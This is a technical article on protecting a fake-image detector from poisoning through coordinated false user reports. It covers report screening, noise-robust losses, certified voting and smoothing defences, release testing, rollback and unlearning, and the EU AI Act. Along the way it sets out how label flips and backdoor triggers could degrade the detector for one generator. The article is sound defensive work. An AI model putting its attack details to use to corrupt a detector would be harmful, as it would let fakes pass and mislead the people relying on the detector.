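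A classifier trained on the frozen features can learn which directions to use. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained a single linear layer on the features of recent encoders, including DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. All 162,000 fake training images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the classifier generalised well to the other diffusion generators tested. An operator could use such a layer to screen reports, and false reports couldn't corrupt it if it were trained on the trusted set alone.

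An operator who prefers a neighbour vote is safer using more than one neighbour. The method in *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025), which compares images after an extra alignment step, performed poorly with one neighbour because of outliers in its reference set, but was stable with ten to fifty.

A detector's operator could also easily repeat Dey and Islam's count of unsuspicious flips on fakes. They regard it as a research tool because it needs correct labels, but the operator already has correct labels for the trusted set. The operator can pretend to relabel each trusted fake as "real" and count how many would pass the screen. A high count means an attacker would have plenty of fakes to choose from. The operator should do this separately for each generator.

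A reporter who uploads an image may also be able to alter it. Asperti moved AI-generated paintings a long way along CLIP's main directions with nearly invisible changes, none of which altered a pixel by more than 5% of its range. Similar changes might move a fake close to real photographs in CLIP's embedding space, where a false label would look normal. Dey and Islam's results don't cover this attack because FLIP's attacker doesn't alter any images.

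### Why honest corrections get screened out

Operators collect reports because the detector makes mistakes, so the most useful reports are ones that contradict it. This conflicts with screening most just after a new generator appears. In WashU's *Model uses real image to train AI to look for fakes* (2026), the researcher Dhakal explains that images from a new generator start circulating before anyone can train a detector on them. An honest user who reports one as fake disagrees with the detector, and perhaps with the labels of all the neighbouring images, while an attacker who reports it as real agrees with them.

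Using the current detector as the screen would be especially harmful. Ojha and colleagues found that a network trained on ProGAN images caught only 3% to 5% of the fakes from three generators of kinds absent from its training data, while recognising over 99% of real images. It had learned to detect ProGAN's traces and classified everything else as real. As a screen, it would reject about 95% of honest "fake" reports on images from those generators and accept about 95% of false "real" reports.

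Suppose that a screen trained only on trusted images recognises a share $q$ of the new generator's fakes, and that the operator deletes every report that contradicts it. Of $H$ honest and $F$ false labels, $qH$ and $(1-q)F$ remain, so the flip rate becomes

$$\frac{(1-q)F}{(1-q)F + qH}$$

The table applies this to the running example, first with every report counted and then with one report per account.

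| Share of the generator's fakes recognised, $q$ | Flip rate with 2,000 false and 500 honest labels | Flip rate with 400 false and 500 honest labels |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 80% | 44% |
| 5% | 99% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 44% |
| 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 31% | 8% |

A screen that recognises less than half of the fakes makes the data worse. The false labels become a minority only if the screen recognises a larger share of the fakes than the original flip rate, which is 80% here. An operator with a screen that good has less need of the reports. With one report per account, the screen only has to recognise just over 44% of the fakes, so a mediocre screen becomes useful once other measures have reduced the number of false reports.

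Nobody can know $q$ for a new generator without some verified images from it, and $q$ varies widely between generators. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, a classifier on frozen CLIP features recognised 96.3% of fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 61.2% from Midjourney and 12.7% from ADM, another diffusion generator. *SSAFE* (2026) likewise found that recent generators lie at very different distances from one another in a frozen encoder's features. A classifier's success on one new generator is therefore weak evidence that it will recognise fakes from the next.

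Screening works better on reports about genuine photographs. The same CLIP-based classifier correctly identified 92.3% of real images, so a screen using it would keep about 92% of photographers' honest "this is real" corrections and reject about 92% of false claims that their pictures are fake. An operator could reasonably delete "fake" reports that contradict the screen when a trusted source vouches for the photograph, but should be much more cautious about deleting other "fake" reports.

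It is safer to hold back the reports that contradict the screen and look for groups among them. If a few dozen images reported as fake resemble one another, they may come from a new generator. A reviewer can check a sample, preferably by comparing it with images that the operator has made with the suspected generator. If the reports prove correct, the operator should search for similar images among the reports that the screen accepted. In the running example, most of the attacker's 2,000 false labels would be there.

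## Training methods that withstand some wrong labels

Some false labels will get past any screen, so an operator may want a training method that tolerates them. Methods built for honest mistakes cope well with errors scattered over the data, but fail when most of the labels in one group are false. Other methods provide a certificate, which is a proof that a given prediction would stay the same if up to a stated number of labels were flipped, wherever the flips are. On CIFAR-10, the published certificates cover at most about 1,000 flips, half the 2,000 false reports in the running example.

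### Losses that limit the pull of one example

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a label that contradicts a confident detector strongly affects training. Absolute error is a simple alternative. Its loss is $1-s$ if the label is "fake" and $s$ if it is "real", so it never exceeds 1.

Let $z$ be the network's raw output, which it converts to a score with $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a fake that scores 0.99 is labeled "real". The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is 0.99 under cross-entropy, but only $s(1-s)$, or about 0.01, under absolute error. The false label's effect on the training update is therefore about a hundred times smaller under absolute error.

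Absolute error also tolerates symmetric flips. If $\ell$ is the loss with the correct label, the loss with the wrong one is $1-\ell$. Flipping each label with probability $r$ gives an average of

$$(1-r)\,\ell + r\,(1-\ell) = r + (1-2r)\,\ell$$

When $r$ is below one half, the detector with the lowest loss on the correct labels also has the lowest loss on the flipped ones.

In the running example, however, absolute error makes matters worse. If the new generator's images all get the same score $s$, their average loss is $0.2(1-s) + 0.8s$, which is lowest at $s = 0$. Cross-entropy would give them a score of 0.2, so switching to absolute error removes the honest reports' remaining effect on the score.

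The loss also weakens honest corrections, because it reduces the influence of any label that the current detector confidently disagrees with, whether the label is right or wrong. If the detector gives a fake a 0.02 probability of being fake, a correct label of "fake" produces a gradient 50 times smaller than it would under cross-entropy.

Differentially private training limits each example's influence more strictly. It was designed to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset, but it also limits how much a few changed examples can affect the model, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. The guarantee weakens as the number of changed examples grows, so it offers little protection against 2,000 reports that all push the model in the same direction.

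### Correcting for an estimated flip rate

If the operator knows how often labels are wrong, training can allow for it. As before, $a$ is the share of fakes labelled "real" and $b$ the share of real images labelled "fake", so a correct score $s$ corresponds to a share of $(1-a-b)s + b$ "fake" labels. The correction compares this adjusted figure with the reported label, instead of using the score itself:

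$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln\big[(1-a-b)\,s + b\big] & \text{if the label is "fake"} \\ -\ln\big[1 - b - (1-a-b)\,s\big] & \text{if the label is "real"} \end{cases}$$

For a group of similar images in which a share $f$ of the labels are "fake", the loss is lowest at

$$s = \frac{f-b}{1-a-b}$$

or at 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0$, for instance, obvious fakes have $f = 0.7$, and the correction restores their score to 1.

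If half of the million trusted images in the running example are fakes, the 2,000 false labels affect about 0.4% of all fakes, so $a = 0.004$. For the new generator, $f$ is 0.2, and the correction raises the score from 0.200 to 0.201.

Using the group's own rate, $a = 0.8$, gives the right score of 1 for that generator. But if the operator applied this rate to every image, any image with more than a one-in-ten chance of being fake would score above 0.5. So the operator needs a separate rate for each generator.

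A rough estimate of $a$ is enough, because any value above 0.6 brings the new generator's score above one half, and an accurate check of 50 labels from the group would usually give an estimate between 0.69 and 0.91. After that check, however, the operator knows that the group is full of false labels and could relabel it instead.

Separate flip rates for each class don't solve this problem when the only classes are "real" and "fake", because the rate for fakes averages over all generators. In Dey and Islam's backdoor attack on the dogs in CIFAR-10, the overall flip rate was 3%, but it was 28% for dogs and 0.2% for everything else. Separate rates would reveal that concentration because dogs are one of the dataset's ten classes.

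Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) note in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* that many methods, including those of Natarajan and colleagues (2013) and Patrini and colleagues (2017), succeed against random label flips, but that flips chosen by an attacker are harder to withstand.

### Extra weight for trusted images

An operator can also count trusted images more heavily than reported ones, provided that some of them come from the new generator. If the operator adds $n$ verified fakes from it and counts each one $w$ times, correct labels outnumber false ones once

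$$500 + wn > 2{,}000$$

A hundred verified fakes with a weight of 16 would be enough. However, the network could memorise those hundred images without learning what the generator's images have in common, so adding more verified fakes is safer than increasing their weight.

### Many models that vote

Certificates do not depend on an estimated flip rate or on which labels are false. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences*, an October 2026 paper, describes voting as the most popular way to obtain them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data among many models so that each label affects only one vote.

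1. Assign every training image to one of $k$ groups, using only its pixels.
2. Train one model on each group, with a fixed random seed so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. Show a new image to all $k$ models and take the most common answer.

Suppose that 250 models vote on an image, 170 for "fake" and 80 for "real". In the worst case, each flipped label changes one model's vote, which shrinks the lead by two. After 44 flips, "fake" still wins by 126 to 124, and after 45 the vote is tied. Levine and Feizi number the classes and break ties in favour of the lower number, so the certificate is 44 flips if "real" has the lower number and 45 if "fake" does.

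For two classes, the number of flips that cannot change the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{winner}} - n_{\text{loser}} - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the loser and 0 otherwise. The true number may be much higher, since a single label often won't change a model's vote.

The operator has only the reported labels, but the proof also applies when starting from those. If models trained on them vote 170 to 80, correcting up to 44 labels could not change the answer. So if no more than 44 labels are false, correct labels would have produced the same answer, though it can still be wrong, as any detector's can.

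Splitting the data leaves each model with few examples. Levine and Feizi's version for label flips reduces this problem. It assumes that an attacker can change labels but not images, so a self-supervised network can learn features from every training image without using any labels. All the voting models share these features, and each learns only from the labels in its own group.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The certified number is the number of flips at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

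| Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified flips | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 47 minutes |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

The times don't include training the shared features, and an operator with several GPUs could train the models in parallel. Even when all $k$ models agree, their vote can certify at most $k/2$ flips, so a stronger guarantee requires more models. Going from 50 models to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than two points.

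Without shared features, accuracy fell much further, to 70.2% with 50 models and 44.5% with 1,000. On traffic signs, 400 models with shared features were 95.8% accurate and certified half of the test images against 176 label flips.

One of Levine and Feizi's results looks ideal for a two-class detector. They sorted images of handwritten 1s and 7s into two clusters without using labels, then matched each cluster to a digit by majority vote of the labels. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct answer was certified to hold with up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels flipped.

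This works because the two digits form two natural clusters, but real and fake images often don't, as Yan and colleagues found when they matched the pictures' subjects. If the new generator's images formed their own cluster, a majority vote of its labels would classify it as "real", by 2,000 to 500.

### When the reporter also supplies the image

In the running example, the attacker adds images as well as labels, but Levine and Feizi's label-flip version doesn't allow for added images. It sorts the images by pixel values and assigns them to the models in turn, so one extra image near the start would shift every later image to a different model.

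The operator can avoid this by assigning each image with a hash, a fixed calculation that uses only that image's pixels. When Levine and Feizi tried this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, the certified number fell only from 392 to 387. The shared features must also come from an encoder that the operator froze before the reports arrived, because uploaded images could otherwise influence those features. Levine and Feizi's general theorem, which covers added and deleted images, should then apply, and each added image would change at most one vote.

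All false labels on the same image count as one flip, so if the operator accepts a label only when three accounts agree, the attacker's 2,000 reports produce at most 666 flips.

The certificate also covers images that contain a backdoor trigger, because the operator calculates it for the image as uploaded. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes this point about voting defences in general.

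### Smoothing over random labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues certify predictions without splitting the data. Their prediction for an image is the most common answer that many classifiers would give if each were trained after a new round of random flips, in which every training label had a small probability $q$ of being flipped. If nearly all of these classifiers would give the same answer, a limited number of deliberate flips cannot change the majority.

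With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the most common answer. That answer survives $r$ deliberate flips if

$$r \le \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

Certifying many flips requires $p$ to be extremely close to 1. With $q = 0.12$, a probability of 0.99 certifies one flip. Certifying 100 flips requires the probability of any other answer to be below about $10^{-132}$, which nobody could establish by repeating the training.

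Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore calculate a bound instead of running the experiment. They fit a linear classifier on fixed features by least squares. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate how random flips would affect it. A version of the bound that takes more computation certifies about twice as many flips for the same $p$.

On CIFAR-10, the method certified half of the test images against 175 label flips, fewer than half the number certified with Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models. It also lowered accuracy on handwritten 1s and 7s, from 99.1% for an undefended classifier to 94.5% for the smoothed one.

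The method did well on the small task of telling dogs from fish, with 1,800 training photographs. A simple attack could change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's answers by flipping at most 23 training labels per answer. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test photographs.

The method takes little computation because the operator never trains hundreds of models. But each prediction requires a sum over all the training labels, or 1,020,000 terms per uploaded image in the running example. The classifier also has to be linear, so its accuracy depends mostly on how well the features separate the classes.

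### Exact certificates for wide networks

The certificates from voting and smoothing are lower bounds, so an answer may stay the same under many more flips than they guarantee. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first exact certificates for neural networks against a poisoning attack. The method determines whether any choice of up to a given number of flips could change an answer.

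As the layers of a neural network become infinitely wide, training it with a certain loss gives the same result as training a support vector machine that measures the similarity of two inputs with the neural tangent kernel, a formula that depends on the network's design. The method relies on this equivalence because finding the worst label flips for a support vector machine is an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly.

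The problem has three yes-or-no variables for each labelled example, and the worst-case time to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested the method on graph networks, which classify linked items such as scientific papers that cite one another. Most of their training sets had ten labelled items per class.

In one test with two classes and 20 labels, an attacker who could flip 5% of the labels could change one label. Under that attack, the most robust network was correct and certified on 79.1% of the papers, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the citations. When the attacker could flip four labels, none of the networks had any certified answers.

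These figures assume the attacker can choose a new set of flips for every paper. A real attacker corrupts the training data once and has to use the same flips against every paper. Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated what share of answers would stay the same whichever single set of flips the attacker chose. With four flips, it was more than 40% for every graph network they compared. Limiting the attacker to one set would probably help less against an attack on one generator, because flips that change the answer for one of its images are likely to change it for the others.

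The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. With high probability, the difference between a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units and the support vector machine shrinks in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$. This ratio is about 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. An operator who wants a firm guarantee could use the support vector machine itself, because the certificate always holds for it.

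### Newer certificates for larger datasets

The exact method is practical only up to a few hundred labels, according to Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They made it much faster by regularising the support vector machine so strongly that every training example gets the same weight. Its answer for an image $x$ then depends only on

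$$\sum_i y_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for "fake" and $-1$ for "real", and $k$ measures similarity. This is a vote of the training labels, weighted by how similar their images are to $x$. The worst attack flips the labels that contribute most to the winning side, one at a time, until the sum changes sign. Finding it requires little more than sorting the contributions.

If the data is already poisoned, such a certificate can protect the attacker's answer. Suppose that $k$ is 1 between two images from the new generator and 0 between one of them and anything else. The labels favor "real" by 2,000 to 500, a lead of 1,500, and each flip reduces the lead by two. The answer "real" is therefore certified against 749 flips if a tie counts as a change. This certificate is valid, but the attacker has already placed far more false labels than it covers.

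On CIFAR-10, the faster method certified some correct answers against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi reported none beyond 500 flips. Strong regularisation can lower accuracy on clean data, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy stayed competitive.

They also combined exact counts with voting by calculating how many flips it would take to change each model's vote, rather than assuming that one flip is enough. In one setup on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 models certified a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. They conclude that very large ensembles may be unnecessary when each model is robust.

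The best earlier ensemble, Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models, used a different kind of classifier and certified 392 flips by a stricter measure. Levine and Feizi counted misclassified images against their method, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues took the median over correctly classified images only. Their result therefore doesn't show that 10 models beat the earlier ensemble.

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 5 seconds with 50 models and just under 2 minutes with 500. At 5 seconds each, 10,000 uploads would take about 14 hours to certify one after another, so an operator might certify only a sample or the disputed cases.

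In November 2026, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reported a label-flip certificate that scales to large graphs. This removes one practical limit of the exact method for graph networks, but not for image classifiers.

### Certified counts against 2,000 false reports

The certified counts on CIFAR-10 are all below the 1,500 flips in Dey and Islam's backdoor attack. An uncertified answer may still survive an attack, but the operator has no proof that it will.

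A larger dataset could support a larger certificate. Divided into groups of 200, the 1,020,000 training images in the running example would supply 5,100 models. On CIFAR-10, 250 models with 200 labels each certified half of the test images against 124 flips. If the votes were equally one-sided here, 5,100 models would certify half of the images against about 2,500 flips. At the same speed per model, training would take about 37 hours on one GPU. (Telling real images from fake ones may well be harder than sorting CIFAR-10, in which case the number would be lower.)

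Even so, this would not solve the problem of the new generator. Only 2,500 reported images come from it, fewer than one for every two models, so most models would train on none of them and would classify its fakes using what they had learned from older generators. If that is enough to recognize the fakes, the detector catches them, and the attacker can do little about it. If not, most models vote "real", and the 500 honest reports can change at most 500 of the 5,100 votes.

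A certificate limits the influence of true reports as much as false ones. It suits an operator who wants to protect what the detector has already learned, such as how to recognise older fakes or avoid flagging genuine photographs, but it is much less useful for learning about a new generator from reports.

Using fewer models lets the detector learn from the reports again, but also allows the attack to work. If the 2,500 images are spread evenly over 250 models, each model trains on about eight false labels and two correct ones.

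An operator with a million trusted labels could train only a tenth of the models on user reports. False reports, however many there were, could then change at most a tenth of the votes, provided that the shared features were fixed beforehand. The same limit would apply to honest reports.

If the operator first reduces the number of false labels, the attack comes closer to the size a certificate can cover. With one report per account, the attacker can flip 400 labels, only slightly more than the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi certified for half of the CIFAR-10 test images. The operator still needs an upper estimate of the number of false labels to compare with the certificate, and can get one from a random audit.

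Defences against label flipping from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data, do not transfer easily to a system that collects user reports. They typically inspect or compare the model updates that the devices send (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025, *AntiFLipper*), and a reporting system receives no such updates.

### Certificates after several retraining rounds

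A certificate applies to one training set, so the operator has to recalculate it after each retraining round and compare it with all the false labels still in the data, not just the latest ones. If the attacker sends 2,000 false reports every month and the operator keeps them all, the certificate would have to cover 24,000 flips after a year.

When the operator retrains, the vote is protected only if each model depends only on the labels in its own group. If all the models start from the previous detector's weights, a false label from an earlier round may have influenced all of them. The operator can avoid this by training each model from scratch, or by updating each model from its own earlier version, as long as a hash keeps every image with the same model from round to round.

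Screening can break the guarantee in the same way. If the operator deletes suspicious labels by comparing each image with its neighbours across the whole dataset, one false label could cause deletions in several groups and change several votes. The operator can preserve the guarantee by screening each group separately, but each image then has fewer neighbours to compare with.

User feedback is harder to handle because the proof treats the other reports as fixed, while real users respond to the detector's answers. If certificates covered every answer users had seen, the attack would not have changed any of them, and honest users would have sent the same reports without it. Only the attacker's own labels would count as flips. But a median certificate leaves up to half of the images uncovered. If the attack changes the answers for some of those images and honest users confirm the mistakes, their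 false labels also count as flips.

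## Testing a retrained detector before release

An operator can compare a retrained detector with the one in service on a set of test images, and hold back the release if the new one is worse. This works well when the set includes images from the generator the attacker targeted, but fails when that generator is too new to be represented. The operator therefore also needs a way to undo a bad release.

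### The release check

To protect against mass false reports like those sent to Gmail, Bursztein recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one. He also recommends a "golden dataset" of curated examples that a classifier must get right before launch. For a fake-image detector, the check could run in this order:

1. **Run both detectors on the same traffic.** In a dark launch, the new detector runs in the background while users see only the current detector's answers. The operator can also replay stored uploads.
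2. **Score both on trusted images.** These play the role of Bursztein's golden dataset and should include known attacks as well as ordinary pictures. The operator must keep them out of training.
3. **Break the scores down.** Calculate the true positive rate for each generator, and the true negative rate for each kind of real image, such as portraits, news photographs and artwork.
4. **Examine the images whose answer changed.** Sort them by direction, then group them by upload source and visual similarity.

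The first step needs no labels, so it can cover far more images than the second, but a changed answer may be an improvement. The trusted images help show which detector is right. If the two detectors use different thresholds, the operator should adjust them so that both detectors have the same true negative rate on trusted images, because a change of threshold could otherwise look like an attack.

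Bursztein also suggests A/B testing, which gives the new classifier to a fraction of users. That is riskier here because those users would respond to a possibly poisoned detector, and their feedback could enter the next round of retraining.

Checking uploads whose answers changed after retraining is a good way to find an attack that targets one generator. Suppose the old and retrained detectors both run on 100,000 uploads, including 1,000 fakes from the targeted generator. False labels change the answer from "fake" to "real" on 450 of those fakes, and ordinary retraining changes the answer on 1% of all other uploads, half in each direction. A random sample of 100 uploads would include about one fake from the targeted generator, compared with about 48 in a random sample of 100 uploads that changed from "fake" to "real".

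### A drop that overall accuracy hides

Suppose a trusted set contains 2,000 images, 50 of them fakes from the targeted generator. The current detector catches 95% of those fakes and the retrained one catches 50%. That adds 22 or 23 errors, which lowers overall accuracy by only about 1.1 points. An operator who blocks a release only when accuracy falls by two points would release the retrained detector. A stricter limit would be hard to apply, because an accuracy of 92.5% measured on 2,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way at 95% confidence.

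The breakdown shows the drop clearly. If the new detector catches 25 of the 50 fakes, its true detection rate is probably between 36% and 64%, given a margin of error of about 14 points.

Fifty images are too few to reveal a milder attack. If the rate falls from 95% to 90%, the new detector misses only two or three more images, which could easily be chance. Both detectors judge the same images, so the operator can count just the ones on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the current detector gets right, and $c$ the number that only the new one gets right. A drop is unlikely to be chance if

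$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

is above about 2. With 24 images lost and one gained, the result is 4.6. With four lost and one gained, it is 1.3.

The next table shows how many images from one generator are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop this way. It assumes that 2% of all the images tested from that generator are fakes that the current detector misses and the new one catches.

| Drop in the share of fakes caught | Images needed from that generator |
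|---|---|
| 20 points | about 45 |
| 10 points | about 110 |
| 5 points | about 280 |
| 2 points | about 1,200 |

Checking 20 generators for five-point drops would take about 5,600 fakes, which an operator with access to the generators can make. But with 20 separate tests, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one shows a false drop, so the operator should repeat a failed test on fresh images before blaming an attacker.

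### Attacks that pass the check

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates poisoning that degrades a whole model from poisoning aimed at a few inputs. Operators can usually detect the first kind by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, but NIST calls the second kind "notoriously challenging to defend against". It says that label flipping is an effective targeted attack whenever the attacker controls the labels, and that researchers therefore mostly study the harder case in which the attacker doesn't. That may be one reason so few experiments resemble an attack through user reports.

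If the trusted set has no images from a new generator, the operator can't use it to measure the retrained detector's accuracy on that generator. Comparing the old and retrained detectors on live traffic may not reveal an attack either, because an attack that only keeps the retrained detector from improving changes few answers. The operator needs verified images from the generator before release, and should keep some of them out of training for testing.

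False labels that build up over several rounds can lower the detection rate too slowly for a comparison with the previous release to catch. Suppose the operator blocks a release when the detection rate for any generator falls by more than five points. A drop of four points per round would never break that rule, yet after ten rounds the rate would have fallen from 95% to 55%. A fixed minimum of 90% would stop the second release, at 87%. The operator can also compare each new detector with one from a year earlier.

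A detector with a backdoor can classify every trusted image correctly if none of them contains the trigger, and an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor with false labels alone. NIST describes methods that search a trained model for a pattern that reliably changes its classifications. These methods rely on the trigger always being in the same place, so they might miss one that covers the whole picture, such as the faint wave that Dey and Islam used.

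### Rolling back and retraining

Bursztein advises preparing an incident process that includes a way to pause processing and a list of whom to call. A detector's operator would first stop new reports from entering training, then restore an earlier version.

Recovery depends on records made before the attack. For each training label, the operator should store the report that produced it, the account that filed the report, the time the server received the report and a hash of the image. If the report came through a business customer, the record should include the customer's identifier for the user who filed it. The operator should also keep every released detector with a list of the labels it trained on, so that it can find every version a suspect account influenced.

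Rolling back takes effect quickly, but the older detector lacks whatever the newer one learned from honest reports, so the next step is to retrain without the suspect accounts. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which concerns models of physical equipment, describes an exact way to do this. The operator restores the weights saved just before the attack began and replays the later training on clean data, which produces the same model as training without the attack would have. This suits an operator who updates the same model each round. If the operator trains from scratch on shuffled data, false labels are present from the first pass, so the whole run has to be repeated.

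Retraining works only if the operator finds enough of the attacker's accounts. In the running example, the attacker's 400 accounts sent 2,000 false labels about the new generator, compared with 500 honest labels. For the accounts the operator finds, the table compares deleting their labels with reversing them, so that "real" becomes "fake".

| Attacking accounts found | Flip rate after deleting their labels | Flip rate after reversing them |
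|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 75% | 60% |
| 200 | 67% | 40% |
| 320 | 44% | 16% |
| 400 | 0% | 0% |

If the operator deletes the attacker's reports, it has to find 301 accounts before honest labels outnumber false ones. Reversing the reports instead lowers that number to 151, but doing this automatically is dangerous. An attacker's account may also have sent true reports, and reversing those, or an innocent user's reports, would create new false labels. The operator should check a sample from each account or group of accounts before reversing any reports.

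In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested retraining when only some of the bad data is known. They put a backdoor into CIFAR-10 by adding a trigger to 500 images and changing their labels. Deleting the identified images and retraining gave no improvement until they had identified at least 80% of the 500. In a second test, they changed only labels, swapping "cat" and "dog" on half the images of each. Accuracy on cats and dogs rose steadily as they identified more of the false labels. An incomplete clean-up may therefore help against ordinary label flips while leaving a backdoor intact.

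### Unlearning without full retraining

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. Exact methods retrain all or part of the model, while approximate methods adjust its weights using a fraction of the computation. The evidence that approximate methods work against poisoning is mixed, and the best results come from the easiest tests.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training compute. No method matched retraining across all the attacks. One of the simplest methods just continues training on the clean data. Against an attack on overall accuracy that used 1,250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2%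 for retraining. But it typically failed against attacks on particular images, and an operator who checked only overall accuracy would miss that failure.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning failed. Poisoned examples seem to move a model's weights further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that training on clean data does little to reverse. Their experiments with simple linear models support both reasons. However, their image attacks altered pixels and kept the labels, so the results don't directly measure how well unlearning removes label flips.

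*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested unlearning methods on flipped labels. It swapped 2,500 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels between pairs of classes and gave each method a list of the swapped labels. With 2,500 flips, four methods restored accuracy on test images but left the model fitting many of the false labels, while five others did well on both measures. With 5,000 flips, one of the four methods that had failed earlier achieved the best balance between the two measures. An earlier paper, *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), found that no method it tested completely removed the effect of swapped image labels.

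These tests assume that the operator has found every false label. Goel and colleagues found that one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, needed only 10% of the poisoned images to remove a backdoor. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the bad examples than to the rest. It lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about nine points, and it failed completely on the swapped cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues think a backdoor depends on a few influential weights, whereas confusion between two classes involves many. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) reduced the method's average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%, but they too were removing backdoor triggers.

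Unlearning may be easier for a detector because it has only two labels, so pushing it away from the wrong one moves it towards the right one. Goel and colleagues tested Scrub, a method that pushes a model away from its answers on the bad examples. To remove a backdoor, Scrub needed fewer of those examples to be identified on medical scans with two possible labels than on CIFAR-10.

Unlearning looks best on ordinary labelling mistakes. de Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, used 310,009 food photographs, about 20% of them mislabelled. One method gave random labels to the images identified as mislabelled, then trained briefly on them with the rest. It raised accuracy from 71.30% to 73.10% in 41 minutes, while retraining took 422 minutes and reached 74.19%. Each figure comes from a single run. They measured overall accuracy and did not test what happens when someone flags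 correct labels as wrong, as an operator might when removing suspect accounts.

An operator who no longer has the training data can try a method from Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*. It works in three steps:

1. Collect new images and give them the same kind of wrong labels as the attack did.
2. Train the poisoned model on them briefly, and record how its weights change.
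3. Move the original weights in the opposite direction, by an amount chosen to undo the damage.

The method recovered much of the accuracy lost to false labels scattered across classes. To counter an attack on one generator, though, the operator would need images from that generator that they knew were fake. It would usually make more sense to train on those images with the correct labels.

Retraining is still safer than unlearning when the operator has the resources for it. If the detector is a small classifier on a frozen encoder's stored features, retraining takes little computation, so unlearning offers little benefit.

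### What NIST and EU law ask for

NIST's taxonomy, which is guidance rather than law, suggests defending against targeted poisoning by controlling access to training data, cleaning and validating the data, and checking where it came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. A log linking labels to reports would supply part of that history, but even with a complete log, a label based on a false report would still be wrong.

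Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses poisoning and feedback loops, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Its fifth paragraph, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists "data or model poisoning" among the vulnerabilities that technical solutions should address where appropriate. According to the non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

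The fourth paragraph, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn in service. Developers must prevent "feedback loops", in which biased outputs affect the system's later inputs, or make them as unlikely as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can shift the data a model receives. Retraining a skewed detector on mistakes that users confirmed as correct could create such a loop.

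Most high-risk obligations were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

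Many fake-image detectors may fall outside these rules. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists biometrics, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice among the areas in Annex III. A detector that police use to assess evidence might qualify as high-risk, but one that a picture marketplace uses to tag uploads probably would not. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. An operator who retrains every month should get legal advice on whether retraining counts as such a change.
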